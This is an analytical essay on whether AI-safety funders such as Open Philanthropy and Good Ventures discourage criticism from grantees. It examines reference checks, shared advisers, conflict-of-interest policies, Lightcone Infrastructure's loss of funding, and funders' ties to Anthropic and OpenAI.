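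Where the boundary is unclear, the funder could describe a few hypothetical projects and say which it would consider. For right-of-center policy work, these might be a briefing for Republican staff, a conservative think tank's paper on AI risk and a campaign by a partisan group. The funder could also say whether taking on a project it won't support would endanger an organization's other grants. The donor wouldn't have to give a motive, because a founder can plan around a limit without knowing the reason for it. Mathers thought the motive mattered, though, because refusing ideas one believes are bad is more defensible than refusing ideas to keep influence with Democrats.

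Funders could also easily publish their refusal rates, with first applications and renewals listed separately. An applicant who knows that 70% of proposals like hers fail has less reason to take a refusal personally. The rates would be less comforting to a group that lost its renewal when nearly every other group kept theirs, so a funder might reasonably send those few groups a fuller explanation.

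A funder could explain each refusal by ticking one of four boxes: no time to evaluate, outside the donor's limits, below the bar on merit, or concerns about the organization. At five minutes each, 1,000 refusals would take about two weeks of one person's time. The second box would be especially useful because a rejected group would know to look for another donor rather than rewrite its proposal. It would also separate Open Philanthropy's judgment from Good Ventures' preferences. Habryka complained that people confused the two when they talked about what Open Philanthropy was "funding", and Muehlhauser agreed that his own team was still inconsistent about this.

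The head of the Center for AI Policy wanted funders to go further and score applications against published criteria, as judges did in the grant competitions for homelessness services that he had helped run for five years. He estimated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, at least $600,000 a year, would pay for a couple of people to develop similar criteria. One grantmaker objected that groups would chase high scores, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. He answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings and overrule misleading totals.

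Detailed scores would help a group understand why a funder thought its work was weak. They would be less help to a group worried about a donor's private preferences, because he accepted that a funder might have to leave those out of the published scores. The four boxes have a similar weakness, since a funder that punished a critic could tick "below the bar on merit". But the false reason would then be in writing, where the officer who had recommended the grant could see it.

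## Reputation among grantmakers, employers and friends

A program officer who isn't sure about an applicant can check most quickly by asking somebody who has worked with her. In a small field, that person may also hire researchers, advise other funders and share friends with many of the people in it. If he says she has shown poor judgment in public, her application may fail without her learning of the remark, because the refusal letter can leave it out.

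In the earlier model of the decision to speak, the risk of losing a grant (p) and the disapproval of colleagues (s) are separate penalties. References connect them, because the funder may consult a colleague who disapproves of the critique. A grantee can then lose money over a criticism that her funder didn't mind or never read.

### What grantmakers hear about applicants

EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, is fairly open about whom it asks for advice. Its staff wrote in response to *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* that they frequently consult technical advisers. They also ask the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which handles complaints about people's behavior, to help review such concerns.

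One of the staff said elsewhere that the team rarely commented on grants. When it did, it might pass on that several people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant who wanted to organize events. Another commenter defended the practice, arguing that funding is one of the few ways the community can enforce basic decency. A critic objected that the team hears mostly complaints, since people don't report conversations that go well, so its picture of an applicant may be unfairly bad.

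Sometimes the information affects a grant without the funder learning what it is. In late 2022 a sister fund gave $73,000 to three people who were starting a recruitment agency with help from another organization. The Community Health team had received confidential complaints about that organization, and a team member couldn't give the fund details that might identify whoever had complained. She had no concerns about the three applicants and didn't recommend rejecting them, but she did recommend a contract defining their roles and the organization's. The fund said it very probably wouldn't have asked for one otherwise. The result looks sensible, and secrecy protected a complainant, but it would also make a false complaint very hard to answer.

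One commenter knew of at least three cases where community organizers had worried about the team's influence over funding. For example, an organizer might fear that their grant wouldn't be renewed if they ignored the team's advice about whether to ban a member. The commenter found it stressful not to know whether to treat the team as a boss or as a neutral mediator. These cases are secondhand and concern local groups, not AI safety organizations.

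"Poor judgment" is a vaguer charge than a complaint about something a person did. It could mean that someone leaked a confidential draft, got a fact wrong in an interview, or criticized an AI company more bluntly than the speaker would have. After two or three people have repeated it, listeners may not know what the person did. Habryka claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who it thought had good judgment about public communication and wouldn't say weird or controversial things. An anonymous forum user alleged that people are blacklisted for trivial reasons, such as speaking badly of somebody's friend, and that phrases like "weak epistemics" disguise the real reason, but admitted never having seen a blacklist. Neither linked a specific refusal to a specific remark.

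### Why funders ask around

Funders rely on references largely because they have little other evidence. The careers organization 80,000 Hours says in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that grants in the field are often hard to judge. A new researcher has a short record, and a policy group's results may take years to appear.

Grantmakers also have little time. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week. By default, only one of them evaluated each application, and Bergal, as chair, gave it a second look. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had similar trouble. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and "trusted outside advisors" who set the size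 of some of its biggest grants within the movement until 2022. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these grantees.

References can be useful even if they are often wrong. Suppose 210 people apply, and ten of them are dishonest or careless with money. If asking around exposes six of those ten but also casts doubt on 5% of the other 200, the funder will doubt sixteen applicants, ten of them wrongly. It might reasonably reject all sixteen, because one fraud can do more damage than a missed project. The ten good applicants get a refusal they can't explain or contest. If people who publish criticism are especially likely to be among those ten, reference checks will discourage criticism even though nobody designed them to.

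Funders have another reason to be cautious about policy work, because one group's blunder can make officials less willing to listen to everyone else. If ten groups could each launch the same ill-advised campaign, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and the natural remedy is to consult other people first.

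### Checking with others before acting

In 2023 Orpheus, a staff member at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted to talk to congressional staff about the risks of AI. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, recounts that Orpheus first consulted ten to twenty people who worked on AI governance. Most thought the idea was important but were unsure about it, and several were encouraging. One fairly prominent person explicitly did not want Orpheus to go.

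Orpheus went anyway, with the employer's approval, and held 50 to 70 meetings with staffers, who were more open-minded than expected. Orpheus concluded that the field's culture was too dismissive of new policy efforts and discouraged people from telling officials plainly what they believed. Orpheus had usually mentioned losing control of AI as one item in a longer list, and later regretted not emphasizing it more. But Orpheus called the fear of politically incompetent newcomers genuine and reasonable.

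Consulting many people makes an objection likely even when the plan is good. If each of fifteen people independently has a 10% chance of objecting, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. Someone who dropped every plan that one respected person opposed would therefore drop about four in five. Orpheus could overrule the objector, but someone hoping for a grant or a job from that person might not have dared to.

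A policy-focused commenter in the 2024 discussion of Open Philanthropy blamed the funder's circle for this habit. The commenter wrote that people in it strongly emphasized "checking-in" before speaking or acting, and criticized action much more readily than inaction. The commenter suspected, though nobody can test this, that the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk would never have appeared if the center's director had been deeply involved in that circle, because he would have had to defend the idea in documents of ten pages or more. The commenter also reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers, but did not name them. The complaint is so similar to Orpheus's that it would be unwise to count the two as independent evidence.

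The same commenter partly defended the gatekeeping, arguing that somebody had to decide who was ready because many people who understood the technical arguments had no policy experience, and many with policy experience were new to the arguments. The commenter thought some of Open Philanthropy's interventions might have been quite useful in preventing harm, and said the blocking had become less severe over time. The commenter disagreed about how much risk to accept from an inexperienced but outspoken advocate, and did not object to networking or avoiding offense.

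A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018, also defended such screening, though it might well have excluded them. The commenter admitted to having been one of the "socially-inept" people who caused problems there, and advised newcomers to visit before moving and let people there judge their personality.

Consulting others before speaking contributes to a chilling effect only if the person still wants to speak afterwards but stays silent because ignoring the advice would damage their standing with those they consulted.

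### The rejected critic of longtermism

Employers judge people by their opinions too. A longtermist organization rejected one forum user for not being convinced of longtermism. Whether that criterion is fair depends mainly on the job, which the user did not specify. If the organization wanted someone to decide which threats to the distant future deserve attention, it could sensibly ask for a person who thought the distant future was a priority. It would have less reason to ask that of an accountant.

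Whether such a rejection punishes dissent depends on how the employer learned about the doubts. If it asks every applicant about longtermism, someone who had the same doubts but never published them would also have been rejected unless they lied. The user's critical essay would then have made no difference, and the case is pure selection. If the employer knew about the doubts only from the essay, someone who had kept them private might have got the job, and publishing is what hurt the user. The user's account fits either case.

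The rejection could discourage criticism in either case, because other people hear about it. An employer that stated the requirement in its job advertisement would at least make clear that it was rejecting applicants for the belief and not for publishing it.

Much also depends on how many employers require agreement. A doubter can ignore one organization that does if twenty others don't, but if nearly all of them do, she will probably leave the field, and the people who remain will find less disagreement among their colleagues.

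### When two funders ask the same person

A second funder helps a critic much less if it relies on the first one's sources. If two funders each refuse 40% of good proposals and decide independently, both will refuse a good proposal only 16% of the time.

Now let both consult the same adviser, who thinks badly of a quarter of good applicants. A bad report always leads to a refusal, and a good report still leads to one 20% of the time. Each funder refuses 40% of good proposals, as before (25% + 75% × 20%). But the chance that both refuse is now

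0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.28, or 28%

| Number of funders | Chance that all refuse, deciding independently | Chance that all refuse, with the same adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |

If funders share an adviser, an applicant's chance of being refused by all of them never falls below 25%, however many funders there are. If the adviser dislikes her, every funder will refuse her. If the group in the earlier model lost its $1.4 million because of a bad report from the adviser, the other funders would replace none of it.

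Real funders are less obedient than this, because they discount some advice and want different things. The Navigation Fund, for example, supported animal groups in areas Good Ventures had withdrawn from. But overlaps between funders are well documented. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy and also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, and she wrote that reading the fund's applications helped her see what Open Philanthropy might support. This probably helped some applicants get funded faster, but it also meant that a person who made a bad impression on her at one funder had made it at both.

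The overlap did not always favor Open Philanthropy's views. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* lists five volunteer managers in December 2020, including Habryka, later among Open Philanthropy's harshest critics. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, was more worried about the social circle as a whole. She had become skeptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision, and suggested hiring full-time managers from a wider pool.

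Open Philanthropy and EA Funds have since separated somewhat. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy employees gave up leadership positions at the Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, to make it more independent. Open Philanthropy had also been matching individual donations to the fund two for one, so to become more independent the fund had to rely more on other donors.

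Coefficient Giving says the newer donors it advises can back organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. That helps a group that Moskovitz dislikes, but it does little for one that Coefficient's own staff think badly of.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Grantmakers have rules about personal ties, but the rules seem designed mainly to prevent favoritism. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that refusing to fund anyone its staff know would rule out some of its best opportunities. Staff must instead tell the people who approve grants about any relevant relationship. Open Philanthropy also used to publish these relationships, but it generally stopped in August 2017, partly to protect privacy, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website.

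Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, anyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant ties, such as relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw.

Coefficient also generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees. An Open Philanthropy employee had earlier joined the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. This surprised a commenter who had never come across the practice in twelve years of working in nonprofits, mostly dealing with British funders. The practice exists elsewhere, though, and Open Society Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Gift Policy* refers staff to separate rules for sitting on grantees' boards.

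The Long-Term Future Fund had a harder choice because it was so small. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, proposed that managers withdraw from decisions about family members and current or recent romantic partners, but only disclose close friendships. He said the fund could spend at most about an hour of its members' combined time on each grant, and often only one or two members knew enough to judge it. If those members withdrew, the others would have to take their word or give up the grant. Critics found the draft too lax and argued that a manager could share what she knew without voting. Habryka preferred to seek more references when a grant's only strong supporters had a conflict, which helps only if the new references don't all come from the same group of friends.

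A critic usually has more to fear from hostility than from favoritism. Habryka's draft partly covered this by encouraging managers to consider disclosing past conflicts with an applicant, including arguments on social media. Coefficient's public summary lists mostly friendly or financial ties, with a general clause for anything else. Neither document specifies what an outside adviser must disclose. A program officer has to list her close friends, but a senior researcher who tells her that an applicant has poor judgment may not have to mention that the applicant once published a harsh review of his work.

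## What happened to grantees who criticized their funder

One way to test whether the fear of retaliation is justified is to look at what funding people received after criticizing their funder, since grants are easier to trace than bad references. Judging each case requires knowing what the critic said and when, how much of the budget came from that funder, what the funder did next, what reason it gave, and what else could explain the outcome. The fullest evidence concerns Lightcone Infrastructure, partly because its head, Habryka, has written so much about it.

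### Lightcone's funding up to 2023

Lightcone once spent about $8 million a year. In his November 2024 appeal to donors, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka names three large funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended giving Lightcone $4.5 million over two years, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Spread evenly, that is $2.25 million a year, or 28% of an $8 million budget.

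FTX collapsed two months later. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees.

Open Philanthropy began to withdraw its support from Lightcone in 2023. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant", a last payment before the funder leaves, for the rest of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving, but it may have had an ordinary one. The 2022 grant had partly supported shared offices in Berkeley, which Lightcone stopped running in early 2023.

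Habryka had also been trying to make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. He helped build the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to allocate grants, then started Lightspeed Grants so that donors other than Tallinn could use something similar. He asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and running costs, but it declined. In June 2024 he wrote that its staff had discouraged him from this work over the years, mostly in casual conversations. He had stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong.

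Neither Habryka nor Moskovitz suggested that Open Philanthropy had refused because of anything Habryka had said. Habryka conceded that it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn should pay, and Moskovitz replied that he wanted more funders too, which weighs against the suspicion that a dominant funder was protecting its position. Moskovitz also regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it.

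### Which came first

Before Good Ventures announced its exits in June 2024, Habryka had received an email about them and understood that Lightcone could no longer get money from Good Ventures. In the comments under the announcement, he told Moskovitz that Moskovitz's grants were harming the world, so this remark can't have caused the loss. He made his claims about right-of-center work that autumn and set out his complaints at length on a podcast in April 2025.

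This order of events rules out the simplest explanation, that Habryka attacked his funder and then lost his grant. It doesn't completely clear Good Ventures, because he was a known critic before June 2024 and his earlier criticism could have counted against him. One participant in the discussion wrote that Habryka was the only person they had ever seen express frustration with Moskovitz, and Moskovitz joked that he could "confirm that Oliver dislikes us especially". Habryka also described long, intense conversations with Open Philanthropy staff up to 2023. Nobody has produced an example of earlier criticism that did count against him.

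Moskovitz gave a different reason, which concerned the whole rationality community. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm. Lightcone runs that community's main website and a campus for its events, so a donor who wanted to stop supporting the community could hardly have kept funding Lightcone.

Other groups that lost access to the money at about the same time offer a rough comparison. Habryka named SPARC and ESPR, two education programs, and groups that build the AI safety and rationality communities in the Czech Republic. Nobody in the discussion suggested that these groups had attacked Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. If they lost funding without criticizing anyone, Lightcone probably would have too. The Czech groups are a better comparison than the education programs, which teach teenagers, because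 Open Philanthropy had reportedly stopped making community-building grants aimed at minors.

Poor results are a less likely explanation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing work it valued and asked what had helped them. Habryka reproduced its estimates, which put the cost per unit of impact at $9 for SPARC, $46 for LessWrong and $88 for 80,000 Hours. He was raising money at the time, and he noted that the survey was only one of many inputs to Open Philanthropy's decisions. But he also reported that most of its AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding, and Moskovitz's remark doesn't depend on LessWrong having failed.

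A broad rule can still punish a critic if the critic is one of the reasons for the rule. Moskovitz wanted to drop areas that caused him pain, and arguments with Habryka may have contributed to it. Determining whether they did would require knowing how Good Ventures decided which areas to drop.

### Two funders with different tolerance

In November 2024, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, said that Open Philanthropy considered it normal for grantees to disagree with it and had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but his best guess was that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant went through, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy would matter much less.

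Muehlhauser said he was replying to only a few of Habryka's points, and he didn't address this one, so it remains a guess by a well-informed but aggrieved person. The guess fits what is known about Lightcone, since Open Philanthropy's staff apparently still thought well of LessWrong while the donor refused to pay. But the same facts would fit equally well if Moskovitz disliked the community and didn't care what Habryka said about him.

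If a grantee believed Habryka, she would be more wary of criticizing Moskovitz than Open Philanthropy. If the group in the earlier model puts the risk at 1% for criticizing Open Philanthropy and 5% for criticizing Moskovitz, the expected losses are $14,000 and $70,000. The grantee might publish a sharp critique of a program officer's strategy and leave out the donor whose preferences shaped it. Outsiders would then see plenty of criticism of Open Philanthropy and conclude that grantees felt free to speak.

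### The podcast and the reply

In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka argued that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff didn't talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions for projects that proved safe on closer inspection.

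If that dating is right, the exit grant may have come before the change of attitude that Habryka blames, and the two may have separate causes. His argument about exceptions also suggests how a critic could lose funding even if nobody wants to punish her. Suppose a program officer likes eight difficult grants but can raise only five a year with the donor. She will probably drop the three that need the most explaining, which may well include a grant to someone who has just insulted the donor.

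The hosts called the episode one-sided, and they and Habryka both regretted the imbalance. Open Philanthropy declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read out at the end. They also offered to record anyone else who wanted to argue with Habryka.

Some listeners objected to his emphasis on reputation. One pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly called that account too narrow. Another, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought the disagreement was mainly moral and that Moskovitz did not want to support the rationality community because he believed it tolerated racism. This was the commenter's interpretation, not a statement by Moskovitz. If it is correct, Good Ventures acted on a judgment about the community's conduct rather than for public relations or revenge.

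### How Lightcone survived

Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million to about $3 million a year and turned to individual donors. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept giving, but Lightcone couldn't rely on it for everything. About half of the people who recommend its grants had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn and an associated charity had also put up $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would therefore pay only half of the next $2.58 million the fund recommended for Lightcone, withholding $1.29 million.

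In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. Habryka later reported that it spent $3.1 million in 2025, net of earnings, and that donations almost exactly covered this. He wanted at least $2 million more for 2026 and expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised, about $57,000 above that threshold.

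None of this indicates that Good Ventures has returned, and Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons doesn't show that he pays for LessWrong.

Few grantees could recover as Lightcone did. LessWrong has millions of visitors, and Habryka wrote that many readers had grown rich on investments they learned about there, such as cryptocurrency and Nvidia shares. A policy group with six employees and no public following would probably have closed. Lightcone's experience could therefore frighten other grantees even though Lightcone survived, and even if they believe its criticism had nothing to do with its loss of funding.

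### Other critics

Cremer and Kemp are the best-known critics who were received fairly well, at least at first. After they published *Democratising Risk*, Cremer thanked a commenter named Nick for publicly reassuring people who might worry about funding. Posting as CarlaZoeC after FTX collapsed, she wrote that FTX had been interested in funding several projects she cared about, including work on how groups reason. She wasn't sure FTX had the right motives, since it may just have been in a hurry to spend.

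She had less success in changing how the movement was run. She met MacAskill, sent him proposals for reform, and followed up with steps for testing decentralized funding. She also offered to advise whoever he hired to lead the project. MacAskill said he was busy and would forward it to his team, and she heard nothing more. This was neglect rather than retaliation, and busy people also neglect many proposals from people who admire them. By then she no longer considered herself an effective altruist, and she was tired of being accused of arguing in bad faith. She had also tried and failed to persuade others to speak to journalists. She thought they refused mostly because they might lose control over how their quotes were used, not because they feared for their grants.

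The 2024 closure of Cremer's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, is poor evidence that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, punished it for her 2021 critique. Oxford University had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of Open Philanthropy's largest grant went unspent because the institute couldn't hire.

Redwood Research received a grant after one of its researchers publicly disagreed with the donor. In a comment on Berger's announcement, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suggested that digital minds research could help with safety. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the moral status of AI systems would become a huge issue. Redwood now has its $36 million grant, and Good Ventures has changed its mind about digital minds. But Greenblatt was answering a skeptical commenter, and his disagreement was very mild. His case suggests that a researcher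 can safely disagree with the donor over a topic, but telling the donor that he is harming the world would be a much stronger criticism.

Two other organizations complained after they had already lost funding or been refused it. Rethink Priorities wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that the opportunities for impact in the areas Good Ventures had dropped now seemed "significantly diminished". The Center for AI Policy published its objections after Open Philanthropy turned it down.

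Some grantees' discontent becomes public only through other people. Habryka had the impression that FAR.AI was quite unhappy because Open Philanthropy pushed it toward training new researchers and away from intellectual work it considered important. FAR.AI didn't make this complaint itself in the discussion, and it runs a grant program that Open Philanthropy paid for. If Habryka was right, FAR.AI had a grievance and a continuing relationship with its funder, but there was no public criticism for Open Philanthropy to react to.

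| Critic | Criticism and timing | Reliance on the funder | What the funder did and its stated reason | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone (Habryka) | Disputes with staff by 2023; harshest public criticism from June 2024 | About 28% of its budget in 2022 | Partial exit in 2023, no reason given; Good Ventures refused further grants by June 2024, citing unwillingness to answer for the rationality community | Closed offices; a rule that also excluded groups not known as critics |
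| Cremer and Kemp | Paper on existential risk studies, 2021 | Cremer's institute had large grants; Kemp's had none listed | No known loss of a grant over the paper; funders promised tolerance | University jobs gave some protection; public attention made punishment costly |
| Redwood (Greenblatt) | Mild disagreement over digital minds, June 2024 | Unclear at the time | $36 million grant by 2026 | Its other research was in demand |
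| Rethink Priorities | Regret over the exits, late 2024 | Much of its recent work on invertebrates | Had already left the area, citing limited capacity and conviction | The loss prompted the comment |
| Center for AI Policy | Published and disputed its rejections, 2025 | Needed new money to survive | Had already refused, citing weak political skills and results | The refusal prompted the criticism |

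### Inferring retaliation from the order of events

None of the five cases in the table clearly shows a funder cutting a grant because of criticism. Even a much longer list of similar cases would leave the question open.

Coincidence alone will produce some suspicious stories. Suppose that 20 grantees criticize a funder in one year, and that the funder ends 10% of its grants at renewal for reasons unrelated to criticism. There is an 88% chance that at least one critic loses a grant. People will hear about that critic, but hardly anyone will mention the critics whose grants were renewed.

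A refusal can also cause the criticism, because someone who has just lost a grant has a fresh grievance and no longer risks losing the grant by speaking. An observer who later finds that many of a funder's critics have no grants may get cause and effect backwards. Checking whether the criticism came before the refusal helps, but outsiders rarely know when someone complained privately. A director might argue with her program officer in March, lose her grant in June and publish her criticism in July. The argument in March could have caused the refusal, even though the published criticism came afterwards.

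Sometimes the same disagreement leads to both criticism and a lack of funding. Habryka thinks Good Ventures' strategy is harmful, and Moskovitz thinks the rationality community has bad norms. Two people who disagree that much are likely to criticize each other and unlikely to fund each other, even if neither is punishing the other.

The known critics are also unusual. Cremer and Kemp had university posts, and Habryka had a large audience and other donors. People who expected punishment and couldn't withstand it would have kept quiet, so they don't appear in the table. A funder that treated every public critic well might still have punished these people if they had spoken. Fame may also protect critics, because cutting off a well-known one would support the criticism.

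A funder could also retaliate without refusing a grant, by renewing a critic's funding for one year instead of three or taking two extra months to answer. A table like this one would still list the critic as having kept their funding.

None of these cases shows what the funder would have decided if the critic had said nothing. Similar grantees who stayed quiet can serve as a comparison, as the Czech groups do for Lightcone, but a reliable comparison needs many more of them. If criticism doubled the chance of losing a renewal from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 critics and 200 comparable quiet grantees to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Probably fewer than 200 AI safety grantees have publicly criticized their main funder. For a single case, the funder's paperwork would be more useful, particularly a program officer's recommendation written before the criticism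 appeared and the donor's response to that recommendation.

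## Criticizing AI companies that funders are tied to

The critics in the previous cases mostly criticized the funder itself. A grantee may also hesitate to criticize an AI company because her funder has invested in it or because the people who decide on her grant have friends and former colleagues at the company. Open Philanthropy and its main donors have had such ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The ties

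In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the grant that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work the money would pay for. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy also disclosed in the account that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

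In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela, Karnofsky's wife, as president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic early in 2025. Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI policy work, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a New York Times article about that investment, published on the day Anthropic went public. Moskovitz had been a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. He and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

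The transfer removes the couple's private interest in the share price. People who live on grants may still have an interest in it, since the shares would be worth billions of dollars and the nonprofit may one day sell them and give the money away. A grantee can't tell whether she might benefit, because she doesn't know which nonprofit it is.

Groups can't easily avoid this tie by applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because Tallinn led the same funding round. When a forum user asked Tallinn whether the safety work he supported had made up for his help to AI companies, he agreed that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that it is unpleasant not to know whether one has done more good than harm. He added that the people who allocate his grants often debate the matter. But he was certain that Anthropic would have found it no harder to get started without its early investors.

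The ties to OpenAI are weaker now. According to the Jacobin article, Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had voted to remove him, lost her board seat.

### Present grants and future donations

People who say these ties discourage criticism have two different worries in mind, and they call for different remedies.

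The older worry is that a funder protects its relationship with a company. Open Philanthropy paid for a partnership with OpenAI because it hoped to influence how the company handled safety. If a grantee had then criticized OpenAI, the company's leaders might have become less willing to listen to Open Philanthropy. A program officer could therefore have discouraged the criticism without a financial motive, sincerely believing that discretion did more for safety. The grantee would still have risked losing her grant.

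The newer worry is about donations that nonprofits hope to receive. Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, and a nonprofit that hopes for some of it has a reason not to offend the companies' staff and founders. For example, a group might think it has a 50% chance of raising $300,000 a year from Anthropic employees, and that signing a hostile letter would lower the chance to 30%. Signing would then cost it an expected $60,000. That is nearly as much as the $70,000 at stake for the heavily dependent group in the earlier model, even though this group has received nothing from Anthropic's staff.

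Nobody could document this kind of retaliation, because an employee who decides to give to a different charity doesn't have to tell anyone. A grantee whose renewal is refused, by contrast, has a dated letter from the funder. It would usually be wrong to call the employee's choice retaliation anyway, since people are free to prefer charities that don't call their employer dangerous.

Employees may also disagree about which criticism is fair, so a director who fears offending "Anthropic's donors" is treating thousands of people as if they had one opinion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Some of his former colleagues may share his concerns and prefer to fund groups that voice them.

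An independent second funder helps with the first worry because it gives the group another source of money. It helps with the second worry only if the group stops wanting the extra money, which few nonprofits do.

### Habryka's assessment in 2024

In the same 2024 comment as his claim about right-of-center policy work, Habryka said he thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because the attempt to fire Altman had ruined its relationship with the company. He called criticizing Anthropic "slightly risky". He thought grantees could do it safely if they included some praise and avoided any controversial overall verdict, but that Open Philanthropy would see it as poor judgment to tell Anthropic that it was harming the world or ought to stop.

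He offered this as his sense of the situation and didn't name anyone who had suffered for criticizing either company. It deserves some weight because he had little reason to play the problem down. He attacked Open Philanthropy on almost every other point, but wrote that it had become more reasonable about AI companies and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere.

Another commenter worried more about strategy than tone. They thought Open Philanthropy's leadership had steered much of the field toward evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises certain safeguards as its models become more capable. The commenter attributed the choice largely to a bias toward trusting the companies, and expected people to see it as a mistake within a few years.

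If that is right, criticizing a company can also mean criticizing the funder. A researcher who argues that voluntary company policies don't work is calling Anthropic's promises weak, but she is also implying that her program officer backed the wrong plan, which might be the riskier criticism for her. But the commenter had no access to the funder's deliberations, and someone who doesn't trust the companies could still support evaluations as a way for governments to check what companies tell them.

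### Muehlhauser's list of examples

Some people seemed to doubt that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees often criticized frontier AI companies, so Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of examples. He had sat on Anthropic's board, which gave him a personal reason to show that the funder's ties to the company hadn't silenced anyone.

He called the list a "convenience sample", meaning that the colleague had taken what was easy to find. Of its 32 links, 29 led to posts on X by 18 people. The other three led to an essay, a scorecard published by the Future of Life Institute with several grantees among the graders, and an open letter whose signers, including several grantees, called on AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk.

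A reader questioned whether Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect section, was a grantee. Muehlhauser's colleague checked and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, so Piper and her colleague Sigal Samuel should not have been on the list. The reader also questioned the listing of Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time to limit conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would fund it again.

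Without the two journalists, 16 people remain. Four of them, including Hazell, were on Open Philanthropy's staff. Their posts are good evidence that the funder let its employees criticize AI companies in public, but employees can ask a manager what is acceptable, which grantees often can't do. Neel Nanda, another of the 16, worked at Google DeepMind and didn't need a grant to pay his salary.

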